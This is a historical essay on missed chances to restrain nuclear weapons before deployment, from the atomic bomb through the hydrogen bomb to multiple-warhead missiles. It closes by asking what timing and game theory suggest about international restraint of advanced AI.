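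Bush came to agree with part of Bohr's view. In September 1944 he and the chemist James Conant advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They recommended sharing the science, but not the manufacturing and military details, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. Their forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

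### The last weeks before Hiroshima

By the spring of 1945 the question had shifted from whether to build the bomb to what to do with it. Jennet Conant, a granddaughter of James Conant and the author of a book on Los Alamos, told the story in the magazine Alta in 2023. A group at the project's Chicago laboratory, including the chemist James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America support around the world and set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb and then issuing an ultimatum. They also wanted the government to study international control and strict inspection, because they did not believe the United States could keep the weapon to itself.

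In June the committee that managed the use of the bomb asked its scientific panel whether a demonstration that killed nobody could make Japan surrender. The panel members, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, considered many suggestions and found no acceptable alternative to using the bomb militarily, a conclusion Ord says they reached reluctantly. Oppenheimer added in a letter to Stimson that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised. According to Conant, most of the project's scientists disagreed. They believed they knew more about the bomb than anyone else and had thought more about its dangers.

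Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. He and 69 others signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and still refused them, and to consider the arms race that using it might start. Oppenheimer forbade Szilard to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, and it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories.

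The petitioners were trying to prevent the bomb's first use, not to undo its invention, and by July they had about three weeks left. Their opponents had serious arguments. Many officials expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more people than the bomb would. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that using the bomb might make a future nuclear war less likely, because people would see how terrible it was. The prevailing view among the scientists, however, was that using it would set a precedent for using such weapons again.

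There was also a worse argument for using the bomb. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord thinks this should have played no part in the decision, and he seems right. But it suggests that people can have a lot to lose even before a technology is deployed. At its peak in 1944, before the bomb had been used, the project employed about 125,000 people and was led by a general.

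Oppenheimer himself advised going ahead at the point that "Oppenheimer moment" now refers to. He did not try to stop the bomb while he was building it, and he helped to stop a colleague from gathering support for restraint. Conant writes that within a month of the bombings, Oppenheimer regretted his position on the role of scientists and began urging the government to seek international control. He told Truman that he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist", and Zaidi and Dafoe cite the poor impression he made as one reason his part in policy in 1946 was limited to drafting a single report.

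### The plan for international control, 1946

That report was unusually ambitious, and for a few months senior officials took it seriously. Stimson's change of mind shows how quickly opinion had moved. In December 1944 he had advised Roosevelt to give the Soviets no atomic information without a real concession, such as more liberal rule at home. In September 1945, just before he retired, he proposed a direct bargain in which the Soviets would refrain from developing the bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic energy and agree not to use its own bombs. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The committee requested a plan from a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority.

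The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 starts from the premise that inspection alone would not work. An inspector at a national uranium plant has to judge what its owner intends to do with the product, and the owner has every reason to mislead him. The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether. The scheme would have worked as follows:

- An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, and every plant that made material suitable for bombs.
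- Nations could still do research and run power stations, with licences and inspections. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel that could not be used in weapons.
- The authority would carry out its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff would recognise new dangers.
- It would spread its plants over several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have comparable plants on theirs.
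- The United States would hand over information, then facilities and finally its bombs, in stages.

Under these rules, any national plant of the forbidden kind would be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to guess at a government's intentions. The plan relied on transparency and early warning rather than punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces this philosophy largely to Oppenheimer.

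The plan had weaknesses. The consultants wrongly believed that denaturing worked. They also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, so the Soviets would have had to reveal their plants and resources while the American stockpile was still growing.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order.

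| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The international authority owns them | Mostly private industry, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Penalties | Little emphasis on punishment | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |
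| Order of steps | Information and facilities first, American bombs last | A survey of Soviet resources first, American bombs last | A ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months, and checks afterwards |

Most of the public quarrel was about the veto, which lets each permanent member of the Security Council block a decision. Baruch wanted to prevent any country from vetoing its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this hardly mattered, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, by war if necessary, whatever the voting rules.

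The order of steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. Baruch was asking them to give up both while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue with the plan. Gromyko's proposal was no fairer, because it required the Americans to destroy their bombs before there was any way to check that the Soviets were not building their own. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, Gromyko later said that Baruch's proposals were unacceptable both as a whole and in their separate parts.

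Many other countries supported Baruch. Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had announced their approval by 19 June, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. In December 1946 ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report that included his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. Talks continued without result, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was urging the new American delegate to withdraw from them because he no longer believed agreement with the Soviets was possible.

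Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, counts it as a serious attempt, while at least one historian has suggested that Baruch designed it as propaganda. The consultants seem to have believed sincerely in their version of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe read the evidence as showing that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to any substantial compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet government.

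### Would an earlier approach have worked?

Bohr made the best case for an earlier agreement. If Roosevelt and Churchill had told Stalin about the project in 1944, they would have given away little, because his spies had already told him. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. By March 1943 Soviet scientists had learned from espionage that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Ord reports a common estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. He concludes that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan risked little, but he is unsure whether it would have done much to prevent the Cold War, or whether it was wise given what people knew at the time.

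Ord also finds that important ideas leaked from the British and American programmes within about two months to two years. He infers that even with security as tight as Los Alamos's, a leading AI developer could not count on having time for safety work at the end. If so, the lead that Carlsmith suggests a cautious company could "burn" may be shorter than it looks.

But espionage weakens the case for Bohr's proposal as well. The information he wanted to offer Stalin was worth less because spies were already supplying much of it. Stalin also knew that his allies had been hiding the project from him. The Americans and Soviets had little trust in each other even while they were allies. When the Soviets openly asked for nuclear materials under the American wartime aid programme, the Americans sent a kilogram of uranium that they had deliberately made impure.

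Stalin's aims are the main obstacle. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines Stalin's correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Molotov suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved, but Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. A scientific adviser had warned a few weeks earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own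 bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

All of this evidence dates from or concerns the period after Hiroshima. In 1943 the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, so Stalin would have had less to give up in 1944 than he did two years later. Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. Truman also avoided telling him clearly about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July 1945.

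Even so, several of the obstacles that defeated Baruch were already there in 1944. To verify that the Soviets had no secret programme, the Americans would have needed access to much of the country. Such access would have threatened the Soviet government's hold on power and given a potential enemy a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides. They call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. They think better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, and that only very different circumstances might have led to an agreement, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, equal military strength on both sides, and leaders who cared much more about the distant future. They also caution that this is a single case and that Soviet sources are comparatively scarce. An approach in 1944 was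 probably worth making, because little would have been lost by trying, but the evidence does not support the claim that it would have succeeded.

The Americans had their own reasons to refuse. After the war, Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. People who predicted a shorter time had better arguments but less access, and Groves controlled so much of the secret information that few could contradict him. Truman came to believe that the American monopoly would last a long time, so he had little reason to give it up in the first year.

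Some people proposed to preserve the American atomic monopoly by force. The military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to give Moscow an ultimatum in 1949: accept the Baruch Plan, or American planes would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher and pacifist, called for threatening war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this did not happen because the public was tired of war, Soviet armies would probably have overrun much of Europe, and officials confident of their lead saw no need to hurry.

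Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening, because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, draws the related lesson that a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. But most of what made the opening possible came late. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the support for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to public fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, the new international institutions and the prestige of the atomic scientists. The public learned of the bomb, and of the scientists who had made it, only in August 1945. By 1946 the advocates of control had all the advantages Bohr had lacked in 1944, but Stalin's crash programme was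 already under way.

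## Could the hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile have been stopped before their first tests?

The plans for international control in 1946 failed partly because nobody could check compliance without sending inspectors all over the Soviet Union. A ban on testing could have kept two later weapons out of service without inspectors. Designers could not rely on a hydrogen bomb, or on a missile carrying several warheads to separate targets, until they had tested it, and other countries could detect the tests from outside. These two weapons are the closest nuclear precedents for restraint before deployment. Neither superpower offered the other a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before the first one, and the United States proposed a ban on multiple warheads only in a form that it expected the Soviets to refuse.

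### The advice of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than splitting heavy ones. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged the others to regain the US lead with an intensive effort to develop this weapon, then called "the Super". The commission consulted its scientific advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

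The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) explains that testing mattered because only an explosion could show whether a design would work. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. If it worked, its builders could increase its power without limit by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The members expected the bomb to be able to devastate hundreds of square miles, which would make it useful mainly for killing civilians.

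All eight members present opposed an all-out effort (the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe), but they disagreed about what the United States should do instead. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally and wrote that it "should never be produced". They argued that American work on it would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could reply about as effectively with atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example of limiting war by holding back.

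Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted President Truman to say publicly that developing the hydrogen bomb was wrong, and to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought this could work "even without control machinery", because the United States would very probably detect another power's test and would still have its atomic bombs. Fermi told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had thought "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

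The majority relied on the Soviets to follow a good example, while Fermi and Rabi proposed a bargain and had a way to find out if the Soviets broke it. This difference is easy to miss because Fermi and Rabi used the stronger moral language.

The same report recommends studying how to make more bomb material and intensifying work on battlefield atomic weapons, and none of the eight committee members was a pacifist. The committee was proposing that the United States give up a weapon it did not have while enlarging its stock of the ones it did. This was a fairly small sacrifice, and the Soviets might have objected to the proposal on those grounds.

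### Seven minutes with Truman

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the hydrogen bomb decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the weapon. Truman then appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Soviets to copy American restraint. Bundy admired both scientists but concedes that neither ever gave a solid reason for this hope.

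The three advisers took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. He announced the decision that day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the weapon or renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody presented Truman with the Fermi–Rabi proposal, which Bundy calls essentially a thermonuclear test ban. Bundy finds no record that anyone asked the two physicists to explain it further.

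Secrecy was one reason the hydrogen bomb was not stopped before its first test. Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Oppenheimer's committee kept quiet about its advice, while Strauss, the physicist Edward Teller and their allies lobbied hard for the weapon. Another reason was the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, which the Soviets had rejected. They might have accepted a more modest plan, but Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any scheme less binding than the Baruch Plan would cause too much dissent within the government to win approval in time.

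### "Technically sweet"

In 1949 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The existing design relied on an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium fuel, probably with the help of large amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and calculations in 1950 suggested that the reaction would die out. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found that radiation from an atomic bomb could squeeze a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignited, which made the reaction far easier to sustain.

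Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition to developing the weapon. He told the 1954 hearing that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, but that the new design was so technically sweet that nobody could argue with it. Karp's "technically sweet" quotation comes from the same testimony. Oppenheimer doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by early 1951.

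This complicates the view that the 1949 report was a moral stand. The new design made the weapon more dangerous, so a purely moral objection should have become stronger. But Oppenheimer had a motive to describe his opposition as technical, because the government was using it against him. In the part of the cross-examination printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the majority had written "never" and had opposed the whole programme.

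Oppenheimer's change of mind is important, even allowing for his situation. His committee was willing to renounce the hydrogen bomb when it looked like a doubtful use of resources, and his own resistance weakened when a good design appeared. People may find restraint easier early in a technology's development partly because they don't expect to give up much.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

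But Oppenheimer had not given up on an agreement. In the spring of 1952 the State Department asked him, Vannevar Bush and three others to advise it on disarmament. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States could offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The Americans would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush stressed that this was only an example of the kind of test case he had in mind.

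The United States had been insisting that any disarmament must begin with disclosure and inspection, a position that had so far produced nothing. John Ferguson, a State Department official, feared that an agreement without inspection would undermine this position by leading people to think that inspection was unnecessary. He did not object that the Americans would be unable to check the agreement.

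The panel also recommended postponing the first American test, which was scheduled for three days before the November presidential election. An outgoing president would be making the decision for his successor, and the panel argued that a test would probably end any chance of an agreement not to test. Bush took the proposal as far as Acheson, who would not try to interfere with a programme with so much momentum. Bundy writes that nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone separately suggested waiting until after the election, Truman thought this would let politics affect national security.

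The United States exploded the device, called Mike, on schedule. The yields below are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) and megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Approximate yield | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | The 1951 design works, in a device of about 80 tons that no aircraft could carry |
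| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | A bomb that an aircraft could carry, partly powered by fusion, with a design that could not easily reach many megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | A version light enough for an aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | The Soviets have a design like the American one of 1951 |

### Was a chance missed?

Bundy believes that "a great opportunity" for arms control may have been missed. He faults the Americans for never trying to get a test ban, though he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one or that it would have lasted. Bundy was not a neutral historian, since he had been the 1952 panel's secretary and later became Oppenheimer's friend. But he criticises Oppenheimer, who still thought on 21 October 1949 that exploring the Super was unavoidable and then rejected it altogether within ten days.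 Bundy suspects that disgust with the weapon's lobbyists pushed Oppenheimer into a weaker position than Fermi and Rabi's.

In *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), the historian Barton Bernstein considered whether the 1952 proposal was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. The proposal had one advantage over the 1949 version because the Americans by then knew how to make the weapon, and could have kept a workable design in reserve while they found out what the Soviets would do.

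Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, was much more pessimistic. In his memoirs he judged that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov joined the work in 1948, before Truman made his decision, so he knew that the Soviets were not simply reacting to it. He did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, but his view fits what is known of Stalin's attitude in 1946.

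Sakharov's judgment leaves almost no basis for the majority's hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. It weakens the case for a test ban less, because even if Stalin had signed in bad faith, he would have had to test the weapon before he could rely on it, and the Americans would then have known he had broken the ban. The case for a ban therefore depends on how much the Americans would have lost by waiting for a Soviet test.

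Strauss argued that the United States would have lost everything by holding back, because the Soviets would have been too far ahead to catch. According to Bundy, Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined this claim by comparing each side's tests. He concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York judged that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct.

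A rough calculation supports him. The Americans needed 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and about 20 months from the 1951 design. If they had stopped all work and restarted from nothing when the Soviets tested in August 1953, then at the same pace they would have had a device in May 1956, about six months after the full-scale Soviet test of 1955. If they had kept the 1951 design on paper without testing it, they would have been ready by April 1955, seven months before the Soviets.

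During any gap, the United States would still have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. Two weeks after Mike, it tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used only fission and was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. The calculation assumes that the Soviets would have progressed at the same speed whatever the Americans did, and a device like Mike was still some way from a usable weapon. But even under different assumptions, the United States would probably not have been at Stalin's mercy.

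The political damage would have been greater. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks any president who had held back alone and then had to announce a Soviet hydrogen bomb would have suffered terribly. This is a strong argument against renouncing the weapon alone. A president could more easily have defended signing an agreement that the Soviets then visibly broke, though probably still with difficulty in the America of 1953.

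Postponement in 1952 would also have had a benefit that nobody could have foreseen. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test, so a delay of even half a year would have left the question to Eisenhower and a new Soviet leadership, neither of them committed to the old positions. They might well have gone ahead anyway, as both programmes were far advanced, and the chance of stopping the hydrogen bomb for good was probably small. Still, a delay would have sacrificed little, and on the evidence the Americans were wrong not to make the offer.

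### Several warheads on one missile

In the 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, largely as a precaution against Soviet missile defences, which more warheads could overwhelm. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of the official Paul Nitze, each new Minuteman III missile was to carry three warheads.

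Multiple-warhead missiles were dangerous because they rewarded whoever fired first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's force and has only half that. If each carries eight, 250 missiles are enough, and the attacker keeps 750. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to launch before its own missiles were destroyed.

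Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains that a ban on multiple-warhead missiles was practical only until one side had tested them enough to trust them. Satellites and radar could observe a flight test, in which one missile releases several warheads. Once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not tell how many warheads it carried, so a ban on deployment would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviets rejected.

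The United States first tested a multiple-warhead missile on 16 August 1968. President Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seem to have been willing to consider a ban in the arms talks they were preparing, but they kept quiet about it to avoid a fight with the military. A few days after the test, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start.

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, when a ban on multiple-warhead missiles was still possible. By June the Americans had made seven test flights of Minuteman missiles with multiple warheads and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium on testing. Inside the government, Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union "stop where we are", with no new missiles, no multiple warheads and no missile defences. He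 warned that an agreement which left some weapons out would divert the arms race into them.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium would limit his options, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. The Pentagon also argued that it needed multiple warheads because it could not reliably monitor Soviet missile defences. That worry was reasonable while both countries were free to build defences, but the new warheads went ahead even after the 1972 treaty limited each side to two small defensive sites. The military expert Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the arms race "didn't skip a beat".

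In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple-warhead missiles, but not on producing them, with on-site inspection. The Americans had nearly finished their tests, so they could have kept making a weapon they knew would work, while the Soviets could never have tested theirs. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, but not on testing, without on-site inspection. That would have let them catch up, and it would have prohibited the two activities hardest to observe.

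Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the inspections to make sure the Soviets would refuse. Krepon agrees in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), and adds that the Americans demanded that the Soviets dismantle their early-warning radars. Congress had been pressing for a ban, and Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer gave the administration a "positive public posture". By the summer of 1970 the Americans had completed their tests, and Moscow would no longer accept a ban on testing alone.

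The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons therefore limited the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. It allowed the Soviets 1,607 land-based missiles and the Americans 1,054. Nixon's officials defended the unequal limits by pointing out that the United States had about 5,900 warheads to the Soviets' 3,700.

The Soviets might not have accepted a fair offer in 1969. Their negotiators did not raise the subject of multiple warheads, though Smith thought they may have been waiting for the Americans to raise it. But they were interested in limiting missile defences, and such limits would have removed much of the reason for multiple warheads. The evidence for a missed chance is better for multiple warheads than for the hydrogen bomb. The two countries were nearly equal in missiles and about to begin talks, officials had a plan ready, and the American scientists who advised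 Kissinger thought intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

### Reluctance to stop while ahead

In both cases the United States had the lead, but its leaders focused mostly on where they were behind or slipping. In 1949 they had just lost their atomic monopoly and saw Soviet power growing in Europe and Asia. Twenty years later the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year. Each new weapon looked like a way to offset Soviet gains, so giving it up seemed dangerous even to people who saw its drawbacks. Nixon also wanted to recover the nuclear superiority of the early 1960s. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," he told his military chiefs in 1971.

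The Soviets did not want to stop while they were behind, either. In 1964 they rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers because it would have made their inferiority permanent. When Johnson pressed Premier Aleksey Kosygin for talks in 1967, Kosygin kept changing the subject. He became more willing in 1968, as the Soviet missile force approached the size of the American one. The best time to ban multiple-warhead missiles was probably the short period when the two sides had almost equal numbers of existing missiles and neither could yet rely on the new ones.

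The lead the Americans protected did not last. The Soviets tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb three years after Mike. They began testing multiple warheads in the summer of 1973, five years after the first American flight, and put them into service in 1974. Their missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, as Smith's agency had warned in 1969. According to the Defense Department's official history, a couple of hundred of these missiles could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

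Kissinger now wanted limits, and in May 1973 he asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles, although the United States already had them in service. Brezhnev flatly refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two governments agreed that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The United States and Russia did not sign a treaty to remove such warheads from land-based missiles until 1993, and it never took effect.

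In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon is rightly unconvinced, since Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had multiple warheads too.

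## Is agreement easier early or late?

Some obstacles to agreement grow with time while others shrink, so two common views about timing are both partly right. Calls for an Oppenheimer moment in AI usually assume that the best chance comes at the start. An equally common view is that governments restrain a weapon only after it has frightened them. A ban on multiple-warhead missiles had its best chance midway through the arms race, when the superpowers were nearly equal.

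### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

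A technology becomes harder to control because people adapt to it. Collingridge gave the example of electricity planners who feared a shortage and built extra power stations. Customers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose to meet the forecast. He also blamed competition, which leads rivals to improve the same product instead of looking for alternatives, and experts who defend the technology they have worked on.

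Collingridge advised people to keep alternatives available, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. He did not conclude that they should halt new technologies. His advice supports releasing an ordinary chatbot carefully and watching what happens, but it comes close to an argument for restraint when applied to a superintelligence that people might be unable to correct. A worldwide halt is also a large decision that might be hard to reverse, so he would presumably have wanted regular reviews.

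The dilemma is often milder than he thought, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A new technology may do harm in familiar ways, as with a new engine, whose exhaust can be analyzed before the engine goes on sale. Engineers cannot calculate every way an airliner or nuclear reactor might fail, but a fairly small number of competent operators can install several layers of protection. Dangerous research can also be easier to control than the products that result from it, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers know one another.

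AI benefits less from these advantages. Private companies pay for most frontier research, and the article lists AI among the technologies that are too loosely defined to control easily. When one name covers many activities, a rule can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Early warnings also do not guarantee early action. Many experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s.

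### What changes with time

The most obvious change is that more governments have the weapon. In 1945 the American government could have stopped all atomic bomb production by itself, but today nine governments would have to agree. Governments also want to justify the money they have spent, as Byrnes did with the Manhattan Project's $2 billion. Armed forces make plans that depend on the weapon. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, so giving them up would have meant paying for more soldiers and tanks.

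Knowledge also spreads, and this may matter more for AI than for nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on limited raw materials found in particular places.

Agreement is also easier before a race has a clear leader, because no side knows yet whom a common limit will hurt most. Once one side is ahead, it has an advantage to protect, and its rivals suspect that any limit it proposes is meant to preserve that advantage.

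But uncertainty about who is winning is also dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Governments that don't know what their rivals have may miscalculate, so shortening that period through faster development could make relations more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that the rush is already leading developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument would be stronger if everyone could be confident of controlling artificial general intelligence once it arrived.

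Time helps in other ways. Evidence of harm alarms the public, which gives politicians a reason to act. Verification methods improve. In the 1960s, American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites, which was impossible when Baruch presented his plan. Rivals may also come to share a vulnerability that neither can escape alone.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how agreement on pollution controls can become easier with time. Those who want controls often lose the first dispute or two, but their arguments become easier to win as the polluting activity grows and engineers find cheaper ways to clean it up. This is a success, according to the article, only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

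Better verification also requires advance work. Hatz summarises a 2023 study in which Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control. Baker concluded that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than tasks inspectors have already managed, provided that the checks focus on chips and governments develop the methods and institutions beforehand.

### Two models of a race

Game theory offers two simple models of why rivals keep racing when both would prefer to stop. Kluth applied both to AI in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026). In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both keep quiet. In *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who doesn't, but if neither swerves,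 they crash.

The invented payoffs below turn these into races between two developers. Higher numbers are better.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −10 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side gets 5 by racing and 3 by halting if its rival halts. If its rival races, the side gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 1 each instead of 3. In chicken, a side that is sure its rival will race should halt, because halting gets it 0 and racing gets it −10. Each side therefore has a reason to appear committed to racing, and if both succeed, they may both race and get −10.

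Only the last row differs between the two games, so which game a government is playing depends on how bad it thinks an unrestrained race would be. A government that sees little danger in AI is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that fears a catastrophe is in a game of chicken. Two governments with different beliefs could therefore be playing different games against each other. If losing control of AI would also kill the winner of the race, winning alone is not worth 5. A government's main remaining reason to race would then be a belief that it would be more careful than its rival.

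Kluth thinks the game of chicken fits AI better, because the players can lose control of events. He borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match on purpose, but either could start a fire by accident.

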